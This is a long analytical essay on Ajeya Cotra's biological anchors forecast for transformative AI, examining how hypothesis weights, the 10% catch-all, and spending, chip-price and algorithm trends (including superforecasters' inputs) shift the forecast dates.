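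The gap in 2050 has several possible causes. Hadshar describes Cotra's spending trend as slowing before it reaches the limit, which would leave the largest project with less money in 2050 than the illustration assumes. Reducing effective compute by a factor of about 2.7 would be enough to bring the total down to 47%. The weights could also explain most of the gap. If the short horizon gets 15% and the long horizon 20%, as in Epoch AI's summary, the illustration gives 48%. We therefore can't tell from the published outputs which of the two sets of weights Cotra used.

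Two thirds of the 50% total for 2050 comes from the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses. The evolution hypothesis contributes about one point, and making its requirement ten times smaller would add only half a point more. Algorithmic progress as a whole matters much more. Without it, the total would fall to 31%. If the requirement halved every two years without limit under every hypothesis, the total would be about 56%.

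Around 2050, multiplying effective compute by ten under every hypothesis raises the probability by only about seven percentage points, because the curves are so wide that a tenfold change moves each one by a quarter of a standard deviation. Large errors in chip prices or budgets can therefore have a fairly modest effect on the probability for a fixed year. They can still move the median year by a long way, because in the 2050s the trends take more than seven years to increase effective compute tenfold.

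### A shortcut for the median

Adding up the weights in order, from the hypothesis that requires the least compute to the one that requires the most, gives running totals of 5, 25, 35, 65, 80 and 90%. The medium horizon covers the range from 35% to 65%, so the 50% point falls exactly in the middle of its share. The median forecast is therefore roughly the year when the largest project can afford the medium horizon's median requirement, which is 2044 or 2045 with the inputs above.

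The shortcut's date is about five years too early by the illustration's own figures, because it assumes that by then a project can certainly afford whatever the three cheaper hypotheses require and certainly can't afford what the long horizon or evolution requires. But the curves overlap, so in 2045 the three cheaper hypotheses contribute about 25 points, not 35, and the two more expensive ones contribute about 4 points, not zero. With 15.5 points from the medium horizon, the total is only 44%.

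Much of the shortfall comes from the genome hypothesis. The shortcut counts all 10 of its points, but the hypothesis supplies only about 5 because its requirement in 2045 is about as hard to meet as the medium horizon's. The short horizon accounts for another 5 points of the shortfall because its curve has a long upper tail. The shortcut would be much more accurate if the curves were narrow and algorithmic progress kept them in the same order.

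The shortcut also gives no sensible dates for the boundaries between hypotheses. The running total is 65% after the medium horizon, but no year marks that boundary, because the hypothesis's bell curve has no upper end and a project can therefore never afford everything it could require. The shortcut does explain why the median is so sensitive to the medium horizon's position in the stack.

Astral Codex Ten makes the related claim that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. The illustration supports this for the middle of the forecast, where moving the whole 90% to the medium horizon raises the probability for 2050 from 50% to 52%. The claim is less accurate for early dates. The same change lowers the probability for 2030 from 11% to 7%, because almost 8 of those 11 points come from the lifetime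 and short horizon hypotheses. The other anchors are therefore important to anyone deciding whether to prepare for TAI within ten years.

### The published forecast

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the full calculation gives these results, according to Epoch AI:

| By the end of the forecast period shown | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | about 8% |
| Before 2050 | about 47% |
| Before 2100 | about 78% |

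The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and it doesn't reach 90% this century. *Biological Anchors*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same two years and almost 80% by 2100. Hadshar gives 46% for 2050 instead of 47%, a negligible difference.

Almost half of the probability lies between 2030 and 2052, when the cumulative probability rises by an average of about two percentage points a year. Between 2050 and 2100 it rises by an average of only 0.6 points a year. The rise slows partly because the inputs reach the limits in the table. Spending reaches its maximum share of GDP, the savings from algorithms run out for one hypothesis after another, and the price of computation stops falling in the late 2070s if it has kept to its trend. The rise also slows because the remaining probability lies in the hypotheses and upper tails that require the most computation.

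Cotra's calculation gave a median of 2052, but she reported 2050. Epoch AI says she preferred a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her inputs justify the rounding, because a gap of three percentage points around 2050 corresponds to less than a factor of three in effective compute, and several inputs, including the long horizon median, were uncertain by more than that.

### What the curve leaves out

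Cotra represented the computation requirement with wide probability distributions, but she entered a single number for each trend. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final curve therefore reflects no uncertainty about prices, spending or algorithms. It quotes Cotra's warning that these numbers were "much more tentative and unstable than my hypothesis distributions".

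The objection is correct, but adding the missing uncertainty would barely change the middle of the forecast if errors in either direction are equally likely. If effective compute in 2050 could easily be a hundred times higher or lower than Cotra assumed, we can treat that as a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Each bell curve's standard deviation then grows from 4 to about 4.5 orders of magnitude, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The illustration's result for 2050 stays at about 50%. Applying the same uncertainty to 2030 raises that year's result from 11% to 13%, though this much uncertainty is generous for such a near date.

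A consistent error in one direction is a bigger problem because it moves the whole curve. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a good test of this by putting other people's forecasts into Cotra's spreadsheet. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions most relevant to Cotra's trends.

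Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of requirements, including the weights, and replaced her trends with the superforecasters' median answers. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years from $35 million in 2024. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the computation required halving every 1.6 years. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

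The illustration gives a little over 22% with the same inputs, and the difference comes from spending on the largest training run. In 2050, that run would cost about $300 million at the superforecasters' rate and about $510 billion on Cotra's trend, or 1,700 times as much. Faster algorithmic progress can't make up for this, because by 2050 the reductions in required compute have reached Cotra's limits under every hypothesis except evolution.

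The superforecasters' inputs can't simply be treated as corrections to Cotra's, because the tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while large companies pay less, and about progress in classifying images, which Cotra expected to be faster than progress towards TAI. Hadshar also noted that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimated cost for the most expensive training run so far already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. The comparison still shows that the date depends on the trends as well as the weights, since the same six weights gave a median of about 2050 with one set of trends and about 2090 with another.

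## What does the 10% for "none of the anchors is enough" do?

Cotra's forecast can't rise above 90%, because the other 10% is in the catch-all, which by her assumption adds nothing this century.

### What the catch-all claims

Under the catch-all, no training run on the scale of evolution or smaller would have produced a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, even if researchers had all the data and training environments they needed. Cotra read her hypotheses broadly, so success with 1e40 FLOP would count for the evolution hypothesis and against the catch-all, even if the method were quite unlike natural selection.

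The catch-all is a much weaker claim than saying that transformative AI will never come. Someone could be certain of the catch-all and still expect transformative AI in 2040, if they also expected somebody to invent methods far better than those of 2020. The catch-all is also separate from the claim that algorithms will stop improving. Cotra's spreadsheet represents improvement with halving times, and a forecaster could choose values that give no progress while being sure that the lifetime anchor is right.

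The 10% covers only the possibility that every anchor is too low, and is not a general allowance for errors in the model. Cotra set aside no matching share for methods that need less compute than every anchor. Filan asked her how the uncertainty inside the model compared with the chance that the whole model runs too early or too late. She called the second uncertainty considerable but thought it was smaller than the spread of about 22 orders of magnitude already in the model.

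The boundary between the evolution hypothesis and the catch-all is blurred. The evolution curve has its median at about 1e41 FLOP, and Cotra deliberately left room above that for researchers who think training would take substantially more computation than all animal brains have ever performed. A requirement of 1e43 FLOP would therefore fit the evolution hypothesis quite well.

The bell curves used earlier for 2050 give a rough idea of the overlap. They put about 10 percentage points of the six anchors' probability above 1e41 FLOP, half from the evolution anchor and most of the rest from the long-horizon anchor. If all of the catch-all's probability also lies above that level, the chance that the requirement exceeds 1e41 FLOP is about 20%, twice the catch-all's weight.

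### Cotra's reasons for about 10%

Cotra gave three reasons for thinking that evolution's computation would probably be enough. One is that machines had already learned some skills that natural selection favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation. For this comparison, Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of our ancestors together performed 3e24 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would have performed the 1e23 FLOP of AlphaStar's training run in about a thirtieth of a second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

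The comparison uses only tasks at which machines have succeeded. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, an ability that took evolution a long time to produce. Machines had barely shown this ability by 2020, so nobody could calculate how efficiently they acquired it. DeepMind also started AlphaStar's training with records of human games, so some of its skill came from brains that evolution had already produced.

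The size of the gap still matters. Humans, the only animals that play StarCraft, appeared at the very end of evolution, so at face value AlphaStar needed about 18 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did. Even if machines' advantage in general learning were a trillion times smaller, the evolution anchor would still be enough.

Cotra also argued that natural selection wastes computation. The carrying capacity of an ecological niche determines how many animals live there, and she thought populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival and reproduction are also noisy signals of intelligence, since a clever animal can easily die of bad luck. Researchers could use smaller populations and test directly for the behaviour they want.

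Anyone who could rerun evolution and adjust it could plausibly make these savings. But researchers would first have to choose a set of possible designs that contains a transformative model and can be searched in a reasonable time, and in 2020 nobody knew how to specify such a set. The estimate of 1e41 FLOP may also be too low. Cotra acknowledged that simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

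Another problem is that evolution may have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. If only one history in a thousand led to human-level intelligence, researchers who repeated the process would need about 1e44 FLOP on average. More efficient search could make up for a factor of a thousand, but no one knows whether the true factor is a thousand or a billion.

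Cotra's remaining reason is that the evolution anchor is so large that few people have grounds to be confident it would fail. It allows for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, trained on far more data than existing trends would suggest. She described it as almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford. That figure is about right if the comparison is with AlphaStar's training run, but $30 billion would have bought enough computation in 2020 to reduce the gap to between 13 and 14 orders of magnitude. Most experts never consider training runs this large, so an expert who is very pessimistic about machine learning may only mean that it will fail at affordable scales, which is compatible with the evolution hypothesis.

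Pessimism from experts who have never thought about a run of 1e41 FLOP shouldn't be read as support for "none of the anchors is enough". But the fact that they haven't thought about it gives much less support to a 90% chance of success, because they have no grounds for confidence that the run would work either.

Cotra's arguments, mainly the first two, make a reasonable case for keeping the catch-all well below one half. They give no reason to prefer 10% to 25%, and Cotra wrote that 25% could be defensible. She did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, but added that she might be missing relevant arguments.

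### How the calculation treats it

Cotra had no way to estimate how much computation would be needed if none of the anchors is enough. In her chart of the combined distribution, she represented this 10% with an arbitrary "dummy distribution", an extra hump to the right of the others. She added it because her plotting software would otherwise have scaled the six anchors up to total 100%. The hump's position doesn't affect the forecast dates.

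Cotra assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if none of the anchors is enough, and she called this assumption somewhat conservative. It assumes more than the catch-all itself, because it also implies that algorithms won't improve enough before 2100 to make the required computation affordable.

Her section on algorithms does mention improvements of that size. In a passage that both Hadshar and Astral Codex Ten quote, she distinguished steady progress from a "breakthrough" that makes training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive. The longer extract in Astral Codex Ten cites data on steady progress, mainly from image classifiers, but none on how likely a breakthrough is.

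Cotra's spreadsheet has two entries for the probability that the requirement is larger than every hypothesis predicts, one for 2025 and one for 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's copy, they are 10% and 3%. Hadshar used Cotra's public spreadsheet as a template and had no tournament forecasts for these entries, so both figures are probably Cotra's. A version with equal weights on all six hypotheses, evidently meant for readers to fill in, has 0% for both.

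The obvious reading, that the catch-all shrinks over time and the anchors absorb the probability it loses, contradicts Cotra's written assumption that the catch-all adds nothing this century. Under that reading, a fall from 10% to 3% would mean that, if no anchor was enough in 2020, there is a 70% chance that a breakthrough brings the requirement within the anchors' range by 2100.

The published results fit the written assumption of a constant catch-all somewhat better. With a constant catch-all, the bell-curve illustration gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If the catch-all falls steadily to 3% and the anchors share the difference in proportion to their weights, the chance is 82%. Cotra's published figure is 78%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the two versions give 61% and 65%, and Hadshar reports about 60%. The bell curves are too crude to settle which version is right,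 but the choice would make little difference to the median, since the shrinking version adds only about one point by 2050.

### How much its size matters

If the catch-all is constant and has probability *c*, the forecast for any year *t* is

P(*t*) = (1 − *c*) × *G*(*t*),

where *G*(*t*) is the probability that a project can afford to train TAI by that year, given that one of the six anchors is right. Cotra's probability for 2050, which Hadshar gives as about 46%, corresponds to *G* = 46 / 90, or 51%, and her 78% for 2100 corresponds to 87%. The median is the year when *G* reaches 0.5 / (1 − *c*).

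With Cotra's 10% catch-all, *G* has to reach 56% for the overall forecast to reach 50%. With 25% it has to reach 67%, and with 50% it would have to reach 100%, which it never does because the curves have no upper end. The table scales her published probabilities to other catch-all percentages and keeps the six weights in the same proportions. The changes in the median come from the bell-curve illustration.

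| Catch-all | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Change in the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 51% | 87% | about 4 years earlier |
| 10% (Cotra) | 8% | 46% | 78% | none |
| 25% | 7% | 38% | 65% | about 9 years later |
| 50% | 4% | 26% | 43% | the curve never passes 50% |

The order of the hypotheses helps explain the change in the median. With a 10% catch-all, the 50% point is halfway through the medium horizon's share of the probability. With a 25% catch-all, the hypotheses that need less compute have only about 29% of the probability and the medium horizon has 25%, so the 50% point is 83% of the way through the medium horizon's share, where the compute requirement is considerably larger.

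The larger the weight on "none of the anchors is enough", the more each added percentage point delays the median. Raising the weight from 10% to 25% delays the median by about nine years, and at about 42% the median moves past 2100. The weight hardly affects the forecast for early dates. Raising it to 25% lowers the probability of TAI by 2030 by only about one percentage point, so Open Philanthropy would have learned much the same from either weight about whether to prepare for TAI within ten years.

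The effect also depends on which hypotheses lose weight. In the table, the extra probability comes from all six in proportion to their weights, but someone can doubt that evolution's computation would be enough without thinking the short horizon any less likely. If the catch-all rises to 25% by taking all 10 of evolution's percentage points and 5 of the long horizon's, the illustration's probability for 2050 falls from 50% to between 47% and 48%, compared with 42% under proportional scaling, and the median moves by only two or three years. The change is smaller because most of the probability moved to the catch-all was already attached to training runs that nobody could afford by 2050.

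For the same reason, the exact boundary between the evolution anchor and the catch-all barely affects the middle of the forecast. It matters more for 2100, when the evolution anchor contributes about five percentage points instead of one.

Cotra assumes that TAI will not arrive this century in the catch-all case. This has little effect on the forecast while the catch-all's weight is small. Suppose instead that the catch-all case includes a 20% chance that something unforeseen produces TAI by 2100. That adds 0.10 × 20%, or 2 percentage points, and raises the forecast from 78% to 80%. If the catch-all had a weight of 50%, the same 20% chance would add 10 points, and the forecast would pass 50% before the end of the century.

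The superforecasters' own forecasts of TAI might seem to support a much larger catch-all. With their forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared this with a survey at the end of the tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave TAI by 2070 only a 3.75% chance, even though the survey required just 15% growth in a year, about half of what Cotra meant. The catch-all would have to be about 90% to explain that difference by itself.

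The superforecasters probably did not mean that. They gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Much of their doubt therefore seems to be about whether capable AI would speed up growth so much. Hadshar also thought they were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. Their answers show that well-informed people can be far more sceptical than Cotra, but don't provide the argument she could not find for a 50% catch-all.

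### Do people underrate leftover categories?

Experimental evidence suggests that people give too little probability to whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, including the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

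Other participants saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. If they had noticed the omissions, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems". One version omitted the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the answers of the group that saw the full diagram, "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. In another version, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, it should have risen to 61% but reached only 23%.

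These participants were not car mechanics, but when Fischhoff and colleagues gave the task to experienced mechanics, their estimate for the leftover category still rose by only about half as much as it should have. The later study *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust completely. Expertise may protect Cotra less than it protects mechanics, who see many cars that fail to start, because no one has seen a transformative model trained.

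If the same bias affected the catch-all, 10% would be too low. In the two versions with non-mechanics, the leftover category should have been roughly three times what people gave it, and tripling Cotra's figure gives 30%. That calculation is only suggestive, because the experiment compared one group's estimates with another's, not with records of real breakdowns. It shows that the answers depended on the list, but not what the right answer was.

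Cotra's catch-all is also narrower than "all other problems", which includes any cause missing from the car diagram. An approach to AI that Cotra overlooked belongs under whichever anchor has a similar compute requirement. Only overlooked obstacles, such as a reason why training gets stuck at every scale, would add to the catch-all. Overlooked shortcuts would shift probability towards the anchors that need less compute, or towards compute requirements below all of the anchors.

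How far the result carries over depends on why people make the mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The last can hardly apply to Cotra, who drew up her own list. Uncertainty about categories could apply, because the evolution curve overlaps so much with the catch-all, but it could push the estimate in either direction. Failing to think of missing causes is the most worrying explanation, because a forecaster cannot easily list obstacles that nobody has met yet.

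*Fault Trees* also reports that people gave a branch more importance when the diagram showed it as two branches. Cotra split the neural network hypothesis into three horizon lengths, which together have 65% of the weight. But she estimated the catch-all before dividing the remaining 90%, and she argued for it separately. The split could have affected the weights within the 90%, but it probably didn't reduce the catch-all.

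The experiments are therefore a reason to run the forecast with 25% as well as 10%, especially as Cotra already considered 25% defensible. They don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the size of the bias depends on how much the list leaves out, and nobody has a complete list for transformative AI.

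## How far do other defensible weights move the date?

A forecaster who keeps Cotra's trends and her 10% catch-all can reach very different dates by redistributing the other 90%. Putting all of it on the lifetime hypothesis gives a median of about 2030 in the bell-curve illustration, while putting all of it on the evolution hypothesis gives only a 48% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Few people would defend either extreme. Under the more moderate weights considered below, the median ranges from about 2038 to about 2070, and modest changes to Cotra's own weights move it by only a few years.

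### What ten percentage points are worth

The forecast is a weighted sum, so the effect of moving weight is easy to calculate. If a forecaster moves an amount δ from hypothesis *a* to hypothesis *b*, the probability for year *t* changes by

δ × (*F*_b − *F*_a),

where *F*_a and *F*_b are the chances, under each hypothesis, that the largest project can afford enough computation by that year. In the illustration for 2050, they run from 94% for lifetime down to 11% for evolution.

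Moving ten percentage points of weight from evolution to lifetime therefore adds 8.3 points to the forecast for 2050 and makes the median about six years earlier. Moving ten points from genome (63%) to the medium horizon (58%) subtracts half a point, so two forecasters can disagree a lot about the genome hypothesis and still give nearly the same date.

The table applies five sets of weights to the same trends. Each set runs from the hypothesis that requires the least computation to the one that requires the most, and the weights in the last row are rounded. The third column uses the stacking shortcut, which adds up the weights in that order to find the hypothesis at which the total reaches 50%.

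| Case | Lifetime / short / genome / medium / long / evolution (%) | 50% point in the stack, and the shortcut's date | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 5 / 20 / 10 / 30 / 15 / 10 | Halfway through medium (2044) | 22% | 50% | 76% | 2050 |
| Epoch AI's version | 5 / 15 / 10 / 30 / 20 / 10 | Two thirds through medium (2057) | 20% | 48% | 75% | 2052 |
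| Equal weights | 15 / 15 / 15 / 15 / 15 / 15 | One third through medium (2040) | 26% | 51% | 76% | 2050 |
| Mostly lifetime and short | 30 / 40 / 5 / 10 / 3 / 2 | Halfway through short (2037) | 44% | 70% | 85% | 2038 |
| One third for long horizon or less | 2 / 8 / 4 / 13 / 6 / 57 | 29% of the way through evolution (2061) | 10% | 27% | 60% | 2070 |

The swapped short and long horizon weights in Epoch AI's summary delay the median by about two years, so the discrepancy matters little in practice. The shortcut would give a delay of 12 or 13 years. It works well for finding which hypothesis contains the median, but it greatly exaggerates the effect of moving the 50% point within one, because any weight taken from the short horizon has to be replaced from the upper part of the medium curve. In the full sum, moving five points from short to long lowers the forecast for 2050 by 5 × (80% − 32%),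 or 2.4 points.

Equal weights give almost the same median as Cotra's, which agrees with what she told Filan. Cotra puts less weight on the lifetime anchor than equal weighting does, which delays the median, and less on the evolution anchor, which brings it forward. Most of the weight she removes from them goes to the medium-horizon hypothesis. These changes have little net effect on the probability of transformative AI by 2050, but they lower the probability by 2036 from 26% to 22%.

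### Two large changes

The row with most of the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses is an invented example. It represents someone who accepts the critics' view that about a human lifetime's computation would be enough, or who expects most training to consist of learning to predict what comes next. These weights move the median 12 years earlier and double the probability for 2036.

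The last row uses Cotra's concession that about one third, instead of 80%, might be the right weight for the long horizon or something that needs less computation. If her 90% total for all six hypotheses stays the same, the first five add up to only 33%. Even if a project could certainly afford what all five require, the forecast would need another 17 points from the evolution hypothesis to reach 50%. It therefore can't reach 50% until evolution's requirement starts to become affordable, which happens in about 2070 in the illustration.

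Cotra also thought a 25% catch-all could be defensible. A forecaster who accepts both concessions gives evolution about 42% and gets a median of about 2078, which is 28 years later than with Cotra's own weights. If all the weight taken from the first five hypotheses went to the catch-all instead of evolution, the six hypotheses would total 43% and the forecast probability could never reach 50%.

The two concessions show that Cotra's reasoning about the anchors, which she presented as open to disagreement, allows dates a generation apart even when everyone agrees on chip prices. They don't mean that she believed these weights.

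### What other forecasters preferred

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* that proposed shifting the whole distribution towards lower requirements. He accepted the framework, comparing it to the climate models scientists use to forecast warming, and thought everyone's timelines should come from some version of it. He argued that even people who believe a shortage of data will hold AI back could use it by putting a lot of probability on very large requirements.

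He gave no weights in the comment and didn't say how large a shift he wanted. He also worried that better algorithms would lower the requirements faster than Cotra projected.

Shifting the whole distribution moves every curve but leaves the weights unchanged. In the illustration, lowering every requirement by one order of magnitude brings the median forward by about five years, to 2045. Lowering them by three brings it to about 2039, close to the result of putting most of the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. Raising every requirement by three orders of magnitude delays the median by 21 years, to about 2071. This delay is almost twice the gain from lowering them by the same amount because spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, after which each further order of magnitude takes much longer to afford.

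Kokotajlo later recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was more accurate, and ending with a median of about 2030. If he had changed only the requirements, the illustration implies that he would have had to lower them by about six and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of several million. He probably lowered them by less, since he changed the other parameters too. Still, a median of 2030 is hard to get from the weights alone, because it takes putting essentially the whole 90% on the lifetime anchor. For a forecaster who thinks all the curves are too high, it is more natural to lower the curves.

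A much smaller change comes from the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn. According to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), he would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If those seven points go to the other five hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the illustration's forecast for 2050 rises from 50% to 54%, and the median comes two or three years earlier.

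Cotra agreed that evolution was inefficient, but took this as a reason to think that as much computation as evolution used would be more than enough. This is compatible with Hobbhahn's point. If an efficient method needs far less computation than evolution used, a hypothesis that requires less is probably right, and weight should move to it from the evolution hypothesis. Someone who cut the evolution hypothesis's weight because they expected even that much computation to be too little would have to move the seven points to the catch-all instead, which would make the median slightly later.

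### Cotra's aggressive and conservative cases

Cotra published an aggressive and a conservative version of her forecast alongside the best guess. These are the results:

| Case | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |

Cotra called 2040 and 2090 her most aggressive and most conservative plausible medians. She described the range as a very broad one that "could potentially be defensible", and it is not a confidence interval. The best guess of 80% by 2100 rounds up the calculated 78%. The illustration gives 22% for 2036, compared with her 18%, so its probabilities for early dates are a little high.

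The gap between 2% and 45% reflects different weights and a change in at least one other input. Hadshar gives Cotra's conservative forecast for the most expensive training run in 2025 as $300 million, compared with $1 billion in the best guess. In the illustration, this change alone lowers the probability for 2036 by only about three percentage points and has no effect by 2050, because spending reaches 1% of GDP in either case.

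The conservative results also imply slower trends or different limits. They rise from 50% in 2090 to 60% in 2100. With the best-guess inputs, the price of computation stops falling in the late 2070s, and by then algorithms have improved as much as Cotra allows. After that, only economic growth increases the computation a project can afford, by about a third each decade. With those inputs, no set of weights could make the illustration's forecast rise by more than about 1.2 points between 2090 and 2100. A catch-all that shrank over the century might add another point. Rounding can't account for the rest, so the conservative case must assume that computation keeps getting cheaper or algorithms keep improving later in the century, as they would if progress were slower and reached its limits later.

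The aggressive case is harder to determine precisely, but changing only the weights could come close to it. Putting the whole 90% on the short horizon gives a 42% probability by 2036, a median of 2038 and an 87% probability by 2100.

Higher spending alone could not raise the illustration's probability to the aggressive case's 45%. On the best-guess trend, the largest training run costs about $45 billion in 2036, when the spending limit of 1% of GDP is about $340 billion. Spending up to the limit would buy about seven times as much computation, but would raise the probability only from 22% to 28%. Reaching 45% with Cotra's weights would take about 2,500 times as much effective compute. The aggressive case must therefore include lower compute requirements, much faster progress in chips or algorithms, or some of each.

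### Changing the trends instead

The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise kept Cotra's distribution of requirements and changed only her trends, the opposite of what the table of weights does. Using the superforecasters' median answers for those trends moved the median date to about 2090.

Hadshar also tried the aggressive and conservative ends of the superforecasters' estimates, because the institute had asked each participant for a range of percentiles as well as a central forecast. The most aggressive inputs combined low estimates for the price of computation with high estimates for spending and algorithmic progress. They gave a 32% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of about 2065. The most conservative inputs combined the opposite estimates and gave a 7% chance by 2050, with a median after 2100. Of the inputs the institute replaced, growth in spending made the biggest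 difference.

The tournament's experts gave broadly similar results, although their most aggressive inputs produced about a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, slightly above Cotra's figure. The group included specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change because too few AI specialists had answered the relevant questions to be analyzed separately.

Replacing the trends moved the median by about 40 years, which seems to suggest that they matter more than the weights, but how much they matter depends on which hypotheses have the weight. Hadshar noted that if the requirements are low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines. To test this, the next table shows the results for three of the earlier sets of weights under both sets of trends.

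| Weights | 2050, Cotra's trends | 2050, superforecasters' trends | Median, Cotra's trends | Median, superforecasters' trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lifetime and short | 70% | 42% | 2038 | 2059 |
| Cotra | 50% | 22% | 2050 | 2085 |
| One third for long horizon or less | 27% | 11% | 2070 | after 2100 |

With Cotra's trends, moving from the first row's weights to the last row's lowers the probability for 2050 by 43 percentage points. Keeping Cotra's weights but switching to the superforecasters' trends lowers it by 28 points. The weights and the trends both have a large effect, and which matters more depends on how far apart the alternatives are. A forecaster who accepts the superforecasters' trends but prefers the first row's weights gets 42% for 2050, not far below Cotra's figure.

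The contrast is greater for single hypotheses. If the whole 90% is on the lifetime hypothesis, switching to the superforecasters' trends delays the median by about four years, from 2030 to 2035 after rounding. If it is on the medium horizon hypothesis, the delay is 37 years, from 2048 to 2085. The lifetime requirement is less than 100 times what Cotra expected a project to be able to afford in 2025. The superforecasters expected less spending but faster algorithmic progress, and because this gap is small, the faster progress makes up for most of the reduction in spending. The medium horizon requirement is so much larger that algorithmic progress reaches its limit long before a project can afford it, and the effect of slower spending growth then accumulates over decades.

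The institute's exercise shows that spending and chip prices matter to anyone who shares Cotra's weights, but matter little to someone confident in the lifetime hypothesis. It can't show that the weights are unimportant, because it never varied them, and its participants did not forecast the 2020 compute requirement.

The superforecasters' trends are also an unusually severe test, because the largest training runs had already exceeded their spending forecast by 2023. Hadshar later chose the inputs she found most plausible, which were mostly closer to Cotra's on prices and spending and closer to the superforecasters' on algorithms. With Cotra's requirements unchanged, these inputs gave about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050. This is seven points above Cotra's result, a smaller shift than either of the two large changes in weights produces. Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast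 because she had not yet formed a view on the distribution of requirements.

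## Is it sound to average hypotheses that contradict one another?

Cotra's hypotheses contradict one another. For example, her forecast gives weight to effective horizons of both one minute and one year for a transformative task, and at most one can be right. Hypotheses can still be sound to average when they conflict. Suppose a shop sent a parcel either by air, which takes three days, or by sea, which takes six weeks, and the customer doesn't know which. If air is 70% likely, the parcel has a 70% chance of arriving within a week.

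This kind of sum gives a correct answer under four conditions:

- The hypotheses exclude one another, so the sum counts no possibility twice.
- The hypotheses and the catch-all together cover every case.
- Each weight is the probability that its hypothesis is true, and the weights add up to 100%.
- Each curve fairly describes what to expect if its hypothesis is true.

Cotra's seven weights add up to 100%, and her catch-all covers any amount of compute larger than the anchors predict, so coverage is not a serious problem. The other conditions are more of a problem.

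### Do the hypotheses exclude one another?

Cotra defined each hypothesis by the distribution the 2020 compute requirement would have if that hypothesis were true. These distributions overlap so much that even learning the exact requirement would not show which hypothesis was right. Suppose the requirement were known to be 1e34 FLOP. With the catch-all excluded, the medium horizon starts at 33% of the probability, and in the bell-curve illustration Bayes' rule raises it only to 44%. The short horizon stays at 22%, the genome gets 15%, the long horizon gets 13%, and lifetime and evolution share the remaining 5% or 6%.

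Hypotheses can be averaged even if their probability curves overlap, as long as the explanations behind the curves exclude one another. A parcel that arrives after two weeks might have come on a delayed plane or an unusually fast ship, but the weighted probabilities for plane and ship can still be added because it travelled only one way. Cotra's broad reading of the hypotheses makes it unclear whether they exclude one another, because a successful training run of 1e34 FLOP would be typical of at least three of them. The average makes sense only if each hypothesis is a claim about why the compute requirement is as large as it is, for example because feedback takes hours.

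On that reading, the three neural network hypotheses exclude one another, since they cover separate ranges of horizon length. One line of the report starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which is inside the medium range, but this is almost certainly an error, because the stated median of about one year fits only a range that starts at 1.7 weeks.

The genome hypothesis is harder to keep separate. On the reading Cotra found more plausible, the genome only indicates how much slow experience an ordinary neural network needs. But that is a claim about the effective horizon of an ordinary network, which the neural network hypotheses already cover. Dividing the genome median by Cotra's central figures for computing power and data points gives the horizon it implies:

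3e33 / (1e16 × 6.5e14) ≈ 460 seconds.

That is about eight minutes, which is in the short range. Scaling down from the medium horizon's median gives about 53 minutes, which is in the medium range. Either way, the genome hypothesis describes a world that another hypothesis already includes. This overlap has little effect on the forecast. Moving the genome hypothesis's ten percentage points to the short horizon raises the illustration's forecast for 2050 by less than two points, and moving them to the medium horizon lowers it by half a point.

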